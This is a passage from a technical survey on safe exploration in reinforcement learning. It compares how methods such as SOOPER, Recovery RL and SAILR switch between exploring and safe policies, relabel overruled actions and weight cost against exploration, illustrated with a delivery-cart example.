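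After the scrape, SOOPER's rule is stricter than a budget for expected cost requires. If the shortcut's true cost were 0.05, a cart that scraped a shelf on one trip in ten and always took the shortcut would have an average cost of 0.054. By counting the scrape, the rule limits the damage on a single trip.

SOOPER's rule can also be too lenient, because a risk that does no harm adds nothing to the cost so far. Suppose the cart can now turn back anywhere at an expected cost of 0.02, and each of twenty metres carries a 1% chance of a collision that ends the trip. With no uncertainty left, the sum is about 0.03 at every metre, so the rule always lets the cart continue. But the chance of a collision over the twenty metres is 18%, well above the budget of 0.10. The safety proof by Wendl and colleagues bounds the expected cost of a takeover only if its step is fixed in advance. Here a collision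 determines when the takeover happens, so the bound does not apply to the whole trip. SAILR's rule would block the cart at the first metre, because the extra risk of about 0.01 is above 0.004.

### Switching too late

A warning comes too late if the safe policy can no longer prevent the accident, as may have happened in some of Recovery RL's tasks. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* reports late switching in a task where a cart has to visit target positions while balancing a pole. A simple brake would not help there, because the pole falls if the cart does nothing. With the thresholds that gave the best compromise, every mistake happened while the safe policy was in control.

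Part of the delay can come from what the rule tests. Thananjeyan and colleagues explain that a critic that rates only states cannot start a recovery until the agent has reached an unsafe state. Their critic rates proposed actions, so it can block the action that would lead there. The two-threshold rule does not fully use this advantage because it tests only the safety policy's own action while the exploring policy is in control. The exploring policy can therefore take a dangerous action if the safety policy still has a good response in the current state.

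Another cause is that a neural network's predictions vary smoothly, while the number of steps back to safety changes abruptly. The number is finite if the pole can still recover, but becomes infinite once the pole leans slightly too far. The network therefore tends to predict a finite number on both sides of that boundary, and the exploring policy keeps control for too long.

To correct this, the method adds a second group of critics that estimate how close the system will come to failure under the safety policy. If the estimate falls within a safety margin, the rule sets the risk to its maximum. In the pole task, using these critics both to train the safety policy and to decide when to switch led to the fewest mistakes and the most targets reached. In a simulated drone task, using them only to decide when to switch led to the fewest mistakes, at most 7 in a run compared with 10, but the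 drone reached fewer targets.

The critics can also be wrong because they have been trained on too little data from the dangerous region. In a typical failed run with the pole, their estimates disagreed strongly just before the mistake. Results depended heavily on the earlier training of the safety policy. One safety policy led to no mistakes in three exploration runs, while another led to more than 25 in its worst run. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* suggests including the disagreement in the switching rule and continuing to train the safety policy during exploration, but does not test either change.

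SOOPER's rule already includes disagreement between its models, along with the cost of following the safe policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest another way to get an earlier warning, by simulating one or more steps ahead with a learned model and checking whether the later states and actions would still pass the test.

### Flickering between policies

With a single threshold, control can keep switching back and forth between the two policies. Suppose the safe policy backs the cart half a metre away from a crowd. The estimated risk falls just below the limit, so the exploring policy drives forward again and triggers another takeover. The cart gets no closer to its goal and keeps returning to positions where the estimated risk reaches the limit.

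Using two thresholds reduces rapid switching between the exploratory and safe policies, much as a thermostat avoids turning a heater on and off every few seconds. In the pole task, each threshold is a number of steps needed to return to safety.

| Safety policy takes over above | Exploring policy resumes below | Result in the pole task |
|---|---|---|
| 70 steps | 70 steps | Many mistakes, but more targets reached |
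| 30 steps | 30 steps | No mistakes in any run, but very few targets reached |
| 70 steps | 30 steps | Best compromise |

The gap between the thresholds means the safety policy has to bring the pole well away from danger before the exploring policy resumes. But a gap made the drone less safe. Equal thresholds gave the fewest mistakes there, while taking over at 20 steps and resuming at 10 made its behavior much less stable. Since a gap doesn't always help, it has to be tested for each machine.

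Control cannot flicker between the policies if the safe policy keeps it until the end of the episode. Yang and colleagues' method switches to the safe policy after the first cost and does not switch back during the episode. SOOPER's formula alone would let the exploring policy resume whenever the sum fell below the budget, but the safety proof assumes that it does not resume.

However, one false alarm near the depot ends exploration for the whole trip. This may be acceptable for a cart that makes hundreds of short trips, but a robot that works continuously has no next episode in which to try again. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem.

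### Never leaving the safe policy

A very strict rule, like a cost estimate that is too high, can keep the agent from collecting the data that would correct it. If the cart always takes the long route, σ for the shortcut stays at 0.10, so SOOPER's rule never permits the shortcut.

Yang and colleagues tested the extreme case by letting the safe policy, called the guide, collect all the data. This was safe, but the exploring policy did not learn to do the task both well and safely from that data alone, even though the guide had been trained to move around widely.

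Even moderate strictness lowers performance. In the pole task, the agent reached about 70% of its targets, compared with 98% for an agent trained without protection. The safety policy kept the cart away from the ends of the track, where some of the targets lay. In two Safety Gym tasks, MASE stayed within its limit in every episode but earned a lower final reward than methods that had broken the limit. Wachi and colleagues attribute this to error bounds that were sometimes too wide and caused unnecessary stops.

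In Recovery RL, the discount factor can have a similar effect. A higher value gives earlier warning of danger, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if it is too high, the critic's risk estimates spread across so much of the maze that safe and unsafe places become hard to tell apart. Lowering the limit to prevent late switching may then keep the agent out of most of the maze.

The simplest remedy is to relax the threshold, which gives up some safety. A better one is to reduce the uncertainty that makes the estimate high, as SOOPER's exploration bonus is meant to do. In a pole swing-up task, Wendl and colleagues found that a larger penalty for uncertainty kept the cost within the budget, with little loss of reward compared with smaller penalties.

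SOOPER also used the safe policy less often as training went on. Better cost estimates can explain part of this, since they cause fewer false alarms. The exploring policy may also have learned to propose fewer actions that trigger a takeover, but it can learn this only if its training data records which of its proposed actions triggered one.

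## What the exploring policy learns when it is overruled

Suppose the cart is at the mouth of the shortcut and there are people in the aisle. The exploring policy proposes driving in because it estimates a return of 10. The safe policy takes over, backs the cart out and finishes the trip by the long route. The return is 5, one less than usual because of the lost time. The exploring policy has to learn from this trip, although the cart never carried out the proposed action.

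If the program records only what the cart did, it stores a return of 5 for backing out. The estimate for driving in stays at 10, so the exploring policy proposes driving in again on the next trip, and the safe policy takes over again. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that a policy trained this way may keep proposing the same unsafe actions, because its training data doesn't link its proposals to what happens next.

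Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, proved a related result for Q-learning, which moves an action's estimated return towards the reward received plus the best estimated return from the next state. If Q-learning records the actions the agent carried out, it converges to the policy that would be best without overrides. The proof requires the agent to carry out every action in every state infinitely often. A working safe policy prevents this for dangerous actions, so the estimate for driving in may never change.

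Langlois and Everitt also trained agents in a small grid world with a bottle of whisky on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random. The Q-learning agent drank the whisky because its updates didn't account for the loss of control. They explain that the same algorithm would learn to avoid the bottle if it recorded the moves the agent had chosen instead of the random ones that replaced them.

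### Recording the proposed action

Recovery RL makes this change, called relabeling. After a takeover, the program stores the new state and reward with the action that the exploring policy proposed. In the cart example, it now records a return of 5 for driving in. If each takeover moves the estimate halfway towards 5, the estimate falls from 10 to 7.5, then 6.25, then about 5.6. The long route is worth 6, so after three takeovers the exploring policy proposes the long route instead.

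The safety critic must be trained on the actions the cart carried out. If it were trained on relabeled data, in which driving into a crowd is always followed by a safe retreat, it would rate driving into a crowd as harmless. Recovery RL therefore keeps two sets of records, one with proposed actions for the exploring policy and one with executed actions for the critic and the recovery policy.

Relabeling made a large difference in the block-lifting task. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that the agent rarely succeeded without it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also stored both actions when they rebuilt Recovery RL in *SafeRL-Kit*, a software library for simulated driving. But they let episodes continue after the first violation, because the agents could not learn to drive well when episodes ended that early.

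*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes the same idea as a change to the environment. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action the agent carries out when its policy proposes $a$ in state $s$. The exploring policy then learns in an environment with

$$P_\phi(s'\mid s,a)=P\big(s'\mid s,\phi(s,a)\big),\qquad r_\phi(s,a)=r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big),$$

where $P$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$. An ordinary learning algorithm can work in this environment without any information about $\phi$.

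*FAITH* (2026) trains a policy with PPO, a common algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to better returns than expected. Each update uses the probability of the action the policy proposed, but the return comes from a run in which a safety filter may have changed that action. The reward contains no safety term.

Relabeled records can go out of date. The critic and recovery policy in Recovery RL keep learning, so a proposal that triggers a takeover early in training may be acceptable later. An old record that assigns a return of 5 to driving in would then steer the cart away from a shortcut that the switching rule now permits. FAITH reduces this problem by training the exploring policy on fresh runs and holding the filter fixed during each update.

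Relabeling also does not teach the policy to avoid a takeover that doesn't lower its return. If proposing to hit a shelf and proposing to brake both make the cart brake, the two proposals earn the same return, and the policy may learn either. This is harmless only while the safe policy remains in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) therefore treats it as critical to use the same safety filter after training as during it. Its robot policies learn to avoid unnecessary corrections because they are trained on the effects of those corrections.

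### Weighting data by which policy acted

Yang and colleagues store the actions the agent carried out, but their switching rule avoids part of the problem. The guide takes over only after the first cost, when the exploring policy has already carried out the harmful action. The records therefore contain both that action and its cost, and no relabeling is needed. The disadvantage is that the agent has to do some harm to learn this.

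The guide's actions after the switch cause another difficulty. They can differ greatly from what the exploring policy would do, and training on such data can make a neural network's value estimates diverge. Yang and colleagues therefore give each recorded step the weight

$$I(s,a)=\min\!\left(\max\!\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)},\,l\right),\,u\right).$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the exploring policy would choose the action, and $b(a\mid s)$ is the probability under the policy that was in control. The limits $l$ and $u$ prevent extreme weights on a few steps. The weight is 1 whenever the exploring policy was in control.

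Suppose the guide brakes in front of a crowd with probability 0.8, and the exploring policy would brake with probability 0.2. If the guide brakes, the recorded step gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Suppose also that the guide steers left with probability 0.1, and the exploring policy would do so with probability 0.5. If the guide steers left, the ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5, which is capped at $u=2$, so the step gets a weight of 2. The program uses these weights to train both the critics and the exploring policy.

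The program calculates and stores each weight when the step happens, so the weight becomes less accurate as the exploring policy changes. Yang and colleagues describe four ablations (tests that remove or replace one part of a method), but none removes only the weights, so the weights' contribution is unclear.

The weights also give the exploring policy no signal that the guide has overruled it. It learns to behave more like the guide through a separate reward for choosing actions the guide would be likely to choose. Yang and colleagues found that their exploring policy became safe on its own. EGPO, an earlier method that learns from an expert's demonstrations, did not produce a policy that was safe on its own, even though the expert had been trained on the real task.

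### Ending the episode at the takeover

An exploring policy needs an incentive to avoid takeovers if it will later have to work without the safe policy, for example because the safe policy needs heavy computation that is available only during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) provides this incentive with SAILR, a method that ends the exploring policy's training record at the moment of takeover. The last entry is the proposed action that the safe policy overruled, with a fixed final reward of −1. The real episode continues, but the exploring policy receives no credit for the rest of it.

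A takeover brings a reward of −1. Ordinary steps bring rewards between 0 and 1, and an accident brings a reward of 0 from then on, so a takeover scores worse than an accident. If every state offers at least one action that does not trigger a takeover, the agent can keep choosing such actions and receive a total of at least 0. The best policy in this modified problem therefore never triggers a takeover.

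SAILR's switching rule meets this condition because it compares each action's estimated cost with that of the safe policy. The lowest estimated cost of any action can never exceed the safe policy's, so the rule always permits at least one action. Under other rules, the agent may reach a dead end where every action triggers a takeover. If the cart can earn 5 on the way to the dead end, it still has 4 after the penalty, which is more than the 3 it would earn on a safe trip.

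This may explain a failure in one of the paper's experiments, where a simulated running robot had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. One version of SAILR used a simple rule that predicted the height after the next action. This version had no violations during training, but the policy it learned was consistently unsafe once the safe policy was removed. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably left some states with no permitted action. Versions that planned several steps ahead produced policies that were safe on their own.

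When the safe policy takes over, the exploring policy receives the same fixed final reward whether the safe policy would finish the delivery or leave the cart standing in an aisle.

### SOOPER's planning problem

SOOPER also ends the episode at a takeover, but in simulation, and with a final reward based on what the safe policy could still earn. Each round of learning has four steps:

1. The cart drives a real episode under the switching rule.
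2. The program adds every step to its data and updates its model of the environment. It can use the safe policy's steps as well, because the next state depends on the action and not on which policy chose it.
3. The program updates its pessimistic estimates of the safe policy's future cost and return.
4. The exploring policy trains on simulated episodes.

The simulation applies the same test as the real cart. Let $F_t$ be the total that SOOPER's switching rule compares with the budget, which is the cost so far plus the pessimistic cost of getting out. If $F_t<d$, the simulated cart takes the action, receives the usual reward and moves to the state that the model predicts, plus random noise. If $F_t\ge d$, the episode ends. The reward at each simulated step is therefore

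$$\tilde r_t=\begin{cases} r(s_t,a_t) & \text{if } F_t<d,\\[2pt] \underline V_{\text{safe}}(s_t) & \text{if } F_t\ge d.\end{cases}$$

The final reward $\underline V_{\text{safe}}(s_t)$ is the lowest return that the safe policy would earn from this state under any plausible model:

$$\underline V_{\text{safe}}(s)=\min_{f\in\mathcal M_n}\mathbb E_{\text{safe},f}\big[r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots\mid s_t=s\big].$$

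Here $\mathcal M_n$ is again the set of plausible models, and the average is over what can happen when the safe policy acts in model $f$. If $\tau$ is the step at which the simulated episode ends, the exploring policy solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\big(\tilde r_t+\lambda_r\,\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\big)\right],$$

where the second term is the exploration bonus.

The cost budget affects this problem only by determining when the episode ends, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it. The exploring policy can also try dangerous plans in simulation without hurting anyone. In the real environment, the switching rule still checks each proposal.

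Wendl and colleagues found that the extra bookkeeping did not make training significantly slower than with the other model-based methods they tested.

### When a takeover is the best choice

Suppose the cart has reached a crowded junction without incurring any cost. The safe policy would earn a return of 6 from there, but the pessimistic estimate from the data is only 5. The table gives the training score of each of the cart's three possible plans, without the exploration bonus. The last three columns show the scores when simulated episodes continue past the takeover, when they end there with a fixed reward of −1 as in SAILR, and when they end there with SOOPER's final reward.

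| Plan | $F_t$, with a budget of 0.10 | Episode continues | Final reward −1 | SOOPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through the crowd | 0.15 | 10 | −1 | 5 |
| Wait for a gap | 0.08 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Use a side aisle | 0.04 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If simulated episodes continue past the takeover, the exploring policy learns to drive through the crowd for a return of 10. The real cart never gets that return, because the safe policy takes over each time and earns 6. With either kind of final reward, the exploring policy learns to wait for a gap and earns 7 without a takeover.

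Suppose that a pallet blocks the way and waiting no longer helps. With a final reward of −1, the cart takes the side aisle for a return of 4, although the safe policy would have done better. With SOOPER's final reward, the exploring policy proposes driving through the crowd because this hands control to the safe policy, and the takeover is worth at least 5. SOOPER's agent therefore avoids a takeover only if it expects a permitted plan to earn more than the pessimistic estimate for the safe policy.

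The estimate has to be pessimistic because an overestimate would make takeovers too attractive. If the safe policy's estimated return were 9, the cart would trigger a takeover that actually earns 6 instead of following the plan worth 7. An underestimate can also lead to a worse choice. If the side aisle were worth 5.5, the cart could choose it over an underestimated takeover that actually earns 6. But more data would raise the estimate towards 6 and correct this mistake.

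### Training without the terminations

Wendl and colleagues tested a version of SOOPER whose simulated episodes did not end at takeovers. They used two simulated tasks. In CartpoleSwingup, a cart has to swing a pole upright while staying within part of its track, and in RaceCar, a car has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Costs stayed high in both tasks, whereas they fell during training when simulated episodes ended at takeovers.

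The switching rule was active in both versions, so the exploring policy without terminations probably kept accumulating costs until the safe policy took over. Wendl and colleagues explain that such an exploring policy gets no information about takeovers. If the most rewarding behavior exceeds the budget, training keeps pushing the policy toward that behavior, and it never reaches the best safe performance.

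The number of takeovers also fell during SOOPER's training, and fewer false alarms can explain part of that drop. But both versions updated their models as data came in, so better estimates alone do not explain why costs fell in only one of them. This difference suggests that the exploring policy learned from the terminations to propose safer actions.

SafeCRPO combines SOOPER's switching rule with the CRPO algorithm. It trains its exploring policy on simulated costs and a budget, without terminations, and it did worse than SOOPER in every task.

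One likely reason is that a plan can fit the budget and still trigger a takeover. On the cart's first trip, the shortcut has a predicted cost of 0.05, but the switching rule uses the pessimistic estimate of 0.15. A policy trained on predicted cost would keep choosing the shortcut, and the safe policy would keep taking over. However, SafeCRPO uses a different learning algorithm from SOOPER, which may account for some of the gap. The test that removed only the terminations is therefore stronger evidence that they help.

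## Weighting safety against exploration

SOOPER still requires choosing two weights. One sets how much reward the exploring policy receives per unit of uncertainty, and the other sets how much uncertainty raises a predicted cost. Other methods put similar weights in different places.

| Place of the weight | Formula | What sets the weight |
|---|---|---|
| A sum of reward, bonus and cost penalty | $\text{return}+w\sigma-\lambda\times\text{cost}$ | The designer, before training |
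| A Lagrange multiplier on cost | $\lambda_{n+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_n+\eta\,(C_n-d)\big)$ | The gap between cost and budget |
| The probability of following the safe policy | $p_n=\max(0,\;1-nv)$ | The amount of training so far |
| A penalty for departing from the safe policy | $r-\omega\log\dfrac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{safe}}(a)}$ | The designer, a schedule, or how safe the exploring policy currently is |

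Here $C_n$ is the policy's expected cost in training round $n$, $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier changes, and $v$ is how much the probability falls each round. The penalty in the last row compares how likely each policy is to choose action $a$.

### A fixed price for harm

Suppose the cart scores each route by its estimated return plus 20σ minus λ times its predicted cost, and takes the route with the higher score.

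| | Long route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 10 | 6 + 0 − 0.2 = 5.8 | 5 + 2 − 0.5 = 6.5 |
| λ = 100 | 6 + 0 − 2 = 4 | 5 + 2 − 5 = 2 |

The cart's choice changes at λ ≈ 33. With λ = 10, it takes the shortcut on its first trip, even though the true cost could be 0.15. If the cost is 0.15, the cart keeps taking the shortcut even after it has learned that the shortcut returns 10 and σ has fallen to zero, because the shortcut still scores 8.5 against 5.8. The cart therefore exceeds its budget on every trip.

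With λ = 100, the cart never tries the shortcut. If the shortcut's true cost is 0.05, this is a mistake even by the cart's own scoring, because the shortcut would score 5 once it was familiar, while the long route scores 4.

Once the cart has learned the returns and costs of both routes, any λ between about 31 and 133 makes it reject a shortcut with a cost of 0.15 and accept one with a cost of 0.05. But this range depends on the returns. If the shortcut returned 20, the range would be 108 to 467, and a cart with λ = 50 would accept a cost of 0.15. The score does not include the budget of 0.10, so a designer must know the returns and costs in advance to choose a λ that enforces it.

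A hard switch compares cost with the budget directly. Under SOOPER's rule, the shortcut's pessimistic cost on the first trip is 0.15, which is too high whether its return is 10 or 1,000. The weights in the score then affect what the exploring policy proposes, while the switch limits what the cart does. How well the switch works still depends on the accuracy of its cost estimate.

Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025) make a similar objection in *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control* to an earlier method that added a barrier term to the reward. This term grows steeply as the system approaches its safety limit. The agent receives one combined signal and cannot easily tell how much comes from the reward and how much from the barrier, so it may have to cross the limit to find out that an action is unsafe.

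A fixed penalty weight can still make an agent more careful. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017), Gregory Kahn and colleagues trained flying robots and a small car to avoid obstacles. A group of neural networks estimated the probability of a collision and the uncertainty of that estimate. The penalty increased with both, and was larger for fast collisions than for slow ones. The robots therefore moved slowly in unfamiliar places and sped up as the predictions became more certain. They still collided during training, but mostly at low speed. This method is an early form of pessimism that uses neither a budget nor a separate safe policy.

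### A price that follows the cost

A Lagrange multiplier is a weight on cost that the program adjusts during training. It rises while the policy's cost is above the budget and falls while the cost is below it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as a learned penalty for breaking the constraint, and warns that it can oscillate or react too slowly to prevent violations.

The cart example shows both problems. Suppose the true cost of the shortcut is 0.15 and the cart already knows the return and cost of both routes. It then takes the shortcut whenever λ is below about 31. Let λ start at 10 and η be 100. Each round has enough trips to measure the average cost.

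In the first round, the cost is 0.05 above the budget, so λ rises by 5. After five rounds on the shortcut, λ reaches 35 and the cart switches to the long route. The cost there is 0.08 below the budget, so λ falls by 8, to 27, and the cart returns to the shortcut. From then on, it takes the shortcut in eight of every thirteen rounds. The average cost is 0.10, which meets the budget, but the cart exceeds the budget in each of those eight rounds.

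A larger η would shorten the first run of violations but make λ swing further. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes a remedy that borrows from PID control, a standard method in engineering. With $e_n=C_n-d$ for the excess cost in round $n$, the multiplier becomes

$$\lambda_n=\max\Big(0,\;K_I\sum_{i\le n}e_i+K_P\,e_n+K_D\max(0,\,C_n-C_{n-1})\Big).$$

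The sum of all past excesses alone gives roughly the ordinary multiplier. The term with $K_P$ responds to the current excess, and the term with $K_D$ responds to a rising cost, even one still within the budget. In a Safety Gym task with a four-legged robot, the $K_P$ term damped oscillations in cost and return. The $K_D$ term could stop the cost from overshooting the budget.

Achiam initially developed Constrained Policy Optimization, which he presents as the first algorithm for constrained deep reinforcement learning to guarantee that every new policy comes close to satisfying the constraint. After tests in Safety Gym showed its limits, he returned to the simpler Lagrange multiplier method and made it more stable.

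*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates the disturbances affecting the cost and compensates for them. The ordinary Lagrange multiplier and the PID version are special cases of its formula. The controller oscillated less in simulation, but the paper leaves tests on real robots to future work.

One multiplier is enough for a single budget over a whole episode, but a separate limit at every state calls for a multiplier that varies with the state. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a method for automated driving, trains a neural network to estimate this multiplier. In theory, the multiplier is zero in a safe state, finite on the boundary of safety, and infinite where no action can satisfy the constraint. The program treats any value above a chosen threshold as infinite. *EigenSafe* (2025) also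 derives a multiplier that should vary with state and action, but found that a single number grew large enough during training to enforce the constraints.

A multiplier can also set the amount of exploration. The learning algorithm used by Yang and colleagues has one multiplier for cost and another for entropy, a measure of how random a policy's choices are. The designer sets a minimum entropy for the exploring policy, and the entropy multiplier rises whenever the policy's entropy falls below that minimum. This makes the designer's job easier, but it encourages undirected exploration. A cart can satisfy the minimum by varying its steering on the long route without exploring the shortcut.

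### Handing over on a schedule

Another way to mix the policies is to let the safe policy act most of the time at first and less often later. Yang and colleagues tested a version called linear decay, in which the probability that the safe policy, or guide, is in control starts at 1 and falls by the same amount each round. The program usually draws a new policy at every step early in training, then shifts to usually drawing one policy for the whole episode.

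The schedule does not depend on how well the exploring policy performs. Suppose the guide has an average cost of 0.02 per trip and the exploring policy 0.30, and the program randomly picks one of them for each trip. To keep the expected cost at or below the budget of 0.10, the guide has to drive at least 71.4% of the trips. If its probability falls linearly from 1 to 0 over 100 rounds, it drops below that level in round 29. If the exploring policy has not improved by then, the expected cost exceeds the budget.

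If the agent chooses randomly between the guide and the exploring policy at every step, the exploring policy acts at least once in 88% of twenty-step trips, even when the guide is chosen with probability 0.9. The guide can correct many of the exploring policy's mistakes at the next step, but it can't undo a collision.

Yang and colleagues compared this linear decay schedule with their other rule, in which the guide takes over after the first cost, on three Safety Gym tasks of increasing difficulty. Linear decay did not keep the agent safe in the two harder tasks, where the goal moves between episodes, and it also produced a worse exploring policy. Yang and colleagues attribute the worse performance to a lack of data from the exploring policy early in training. Under the other rule, the exploring policy starts every episode, so it collects data from the beginning of training.

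That version also has a mixing weight for its training data, which the designers set in advance. It stores the guide's steps and the exploring policy's steps separately, then draws 25% of each training batch from the guide's steps and 75% from the exploring policy's, which are more useful for improving that policy.

### A pull towards the safe policy

An agent can also stay near a safe policy without handing over control to it. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012), by Javier García and Fernando Fernández, describes an early method of this kind. The agent began with a safe but mediocre policy and added small random changes to its actions. The size of these changes set the balance between safety and exploration, since larger changes found improvements faster but carried more risk. If the agent reached a state unlike those it knew, it returned to the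 original policy. García and Fernández tested the method on tasks that included parking a car and hovering a helicopter.

Yang and colleagues put the pull in the reward. Their exploring policy, which they call the student, learns from

$$r+\omega\log\frac{\pi_{\text{guide}}(a)}{\pi(a)}-\alpha\log\pi(a),$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $\pi$ is the student's policy and $\alpha$ is the entropy weight. On average, the middle term is a penalty for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The same expression can be written as

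$$r+\omega\log\pi_{\text{guide}}(a)-(\alpha+\omega)\log\pi(a).$$

The student therefore gets a higher reward for actions the guide would be likely to choose, and for varying its own actions. A stronger pull towards the guide increases both effects.

The weight ω should be large while the student is unsafe and small once it can manage alone. Yang and colleagues therefore set ω equal to β, the Lagrange multiplier on the student's cost. The program adjusts β to reduce

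$$\beta\,\big(d-Q_c\big),$$

where $Q_c$ is the estimated future cost of the student's own choices. When this estimate exceeds the budget, β rises, and the student gets both a larger penalty for cost and a stronger pull towards the guide. When the estimate is below the budget, β falls and the task reward counts for more. Because $Q_c$ describes the student, β does not fall merely because the guide has been keeping the real episodes safe.

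The guide brakes in front of a crowd with probability 0.8 and steers left with probability 0.1. The logarithms are −0.22 and −2.30, so braking has an advantage of 2.08β. If steering left would earn 1 more in task reward, braking still scores higher for the student when β is 1. When β has fallen to 0.1, the advantage of braking is only 0.21, so steering left scores higher. This comparison leaves out the cost penalty and the entropy term.

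A single β is limited because it reflects the student's average safety. If the student drives safely in its usual aisles, the pull toward the guide also weakens in aisles the student has hardly visited, where the guide might help most.

Yang and colleagues tested the adaptive weight by replacing it with a fixed weight in one version and a steadily decreasing weight in another. All three versions were equally safe, but the student took longer to perform well with either replacement.

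Without the switch after the first cost, the student exceeded the budget early in training, although it ended up about as good. In these tests, the switch kept training safe and the adaptive pull made learning faster.

The evidence for this division of labor is narrow. Yang and colleagues ran each version ten times, but they report these results only for their easiest task, where the goal and the single hazard never move. The pull might matter more for safety in a task where the switch after the first cost comes too late.

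### Letting the safety limit set the step size

Garg and colleagues divide existing methods into three groups: random exploration; uncertainty-driven exploration, which tries the least-known actions; and safety-driven exploration, which usually needs a model of the system or a large set of past data. Their method, Safe-ISE, uses uncertainty to choose where to go next and a barrier to limit how far it goes in one step, rather than adding safety and exploration together.

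One application is the heat pump that cools the cabin of an electric vehicle. The agent chooses a temperature setting for the refrigerant, waits for the system to settle, and measures the reward. The reward is higher when the system runs efficiently and the air is close to the desired temperature. The pressure after the compressor must stay below 21 bar. Engineers know one safe starting setting, 15 °C.

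The method works as follows:

1. The agent tries the safe setting and then settings 0.5 °C above and below it, which shows which direction brings the pressure closer to its limit.
2. It fits a Gaussian process to the measured rewards. This gives a predicted reward $\mu(a)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(a)$ for each setting $a$.
3. It rules out settings that are unlikely to be worth trying. For each setting, it calculates $\mu(a)-\big(\mu(a^*)-1.96\,\sigma(a^*)\big)$, where $a^*$ is the best setting so far, and drops the setting if the result is below −0.30.
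4. Of the remaining settings, it picks the one with the highest uncertainty. If that setting lies within the range already explored, the agent goes straight to it.
5. If the setting lies beyond that range, towards the limit, the agent moves only a distance $\Delta a=30/B$ in that direction, where $B$ is the value of the barrier.

The agent takes smaller temperature steps as the pressure rises, from 0.5 °C when $B$ is 60 to 0.2 °C when $B$ is 150. It stops exploring when the pressure comes within 1 bar of the limit or the best setting stops changing.

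The number 30 is a mixing weight, and Garg and colleagues call its choice crucial. A smaller number slows learning, and a larger one can take the agent over the limit in a single step. They set it by hand and shaped the barrier by trial and error. However, uncertainty and predicted reward can't lengthen a step, so the designer doesn't have to decide how much pressure to accept for a given reward.

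The table gives the results in simulation, where the best setting was 24 °C.

| | Safe-ISE | Random | Uncertainty-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings tried | 18 | 25 | 22 |
| Time | 1.5 hours | 2.08 hours | 1.83 hours |
| Distance from the best setting | 0.3 °C | 0.2 °C | 0.5 °C |
| Stayed within the pressure limit | Yes | No | No |

Safe-ISE took 28% less time than random exploration and 18% less than uncertainty-driven exploration. It stopped at 23.7 °C because 24 °C lay inside the 1-bar margin, and this caution reduced its reward by about 0.1%. Safe-ISE probably saved some of the time because the barrier kept it out of the upper part of the 3 °C to 40 °C range, which the other two methods searched in full. Garg and colleagues also give only one result per method, so random exploration's time could reflect good or bad luck.

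Safe-ISE was then tested on a real vehicle in a climate chamber, with pressure limits of 21 bar and 19 bar. It stayed within the limit both times and came within 2% of the best reward. With the stricter limit, it tried fewer settings near the boundary. In both tests the best setting was 14.4 °C, well away from the boundary, so the agent could earn a high reward without going near it.

This approach suits the heat pump because each choice is independent of earlier ones and the pressure rises steadily as the setting moves in one direction. Neither condition holds for a cart, because its position depends on its earlier actions and a small change in steering can make it hit a shelf instead of passing it.

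### Tuning SOOPER's two weights

Wendl and colleagues varied SOOPER's weights one at a time in the pole swing-up task. More pessimism slightly reduced reward, which they regard as part of an inherent trade-off between pessimism and exploration.

In the cart example, pessimism determines how much the cart has to learn before the switching rule lets it take the shortcut. Suppose looking into the shortcut and turning back returns 5, compared with 6 for the long route. After $m$ such visits, let σ be $0.10/\sqrt{m+1}$ for the shortcut and $0.04/\sqrt{m+1}$ for another visit. If the predicted cost stays at 0.05 and the cart adds σ to it, three visits bring the shortcut within the budget of 0.10. If the cart adds 2σ, it needs fifteen visits, as before.

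Each of those visits earns a return 1 lower than the long route, so the cart makes one only if the exploration bonus, which is the bonus weight times σ, is more than 1. With a weight of 20, the bonus is 0.8 and the cart never makes a visit. With a weight of 30, the cart makes one visit, after which σ is too small for another, and it stops before it has learned enough. The weight has to exceed 43 for the cart to make all three visits.

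A bonus can also be too large. Suppose the shortcut has become familiar and a third aisle opens that is safe but returns only 4. There, σ starts at 0.05 and shrinks in the same way. The table gives the return the cart loses compared with always taking the shortcut.

| Bonus weight | What the cart does | Return lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Stays on the long route | 4 on every trip |
| 60 | Looks three times, then uses the shortcut | 15 in total |
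| 1,000 | Looks three times, uses the shortcut, then drives the third aisle 69 times | 429 in total |

Wendl and colleagues found the same pattern in the pole task, where regret was lowest at an intermediate bonus size. With a smaller bonus, the agent explored too little to enlarge its safe set, and with a larger one, it explored for too long at the expense of reward.

The size of the bonus matters less in longer runs, because the loss from exploring too much is temporary. In the cart example, a loss of 429 is about as bad as staying on the long route for 100 trips, but small compared with the 40,000 lost by staying there for 10,000. If the right size is unclear and the switching rule is reliable, a designer planning a long run should therefore prefer a bonus that is somewhat too large to one that is too small.

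The two weights also depend on each other. If the cart adds 2σ to the predicted cost, a bonus weight of 60 is enough for only five of the fifteen visits the cart now needs, and it then returns permanently to the long route. Making all fifteen visits would require a weight of about 97. A designer who makes the agent more pessimistic may therefore have to increase the bonus as well. Wendl and colleagues varied each weight separately, so their results do not show how large this effect is in practice.

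### Why weights from proofs are so large

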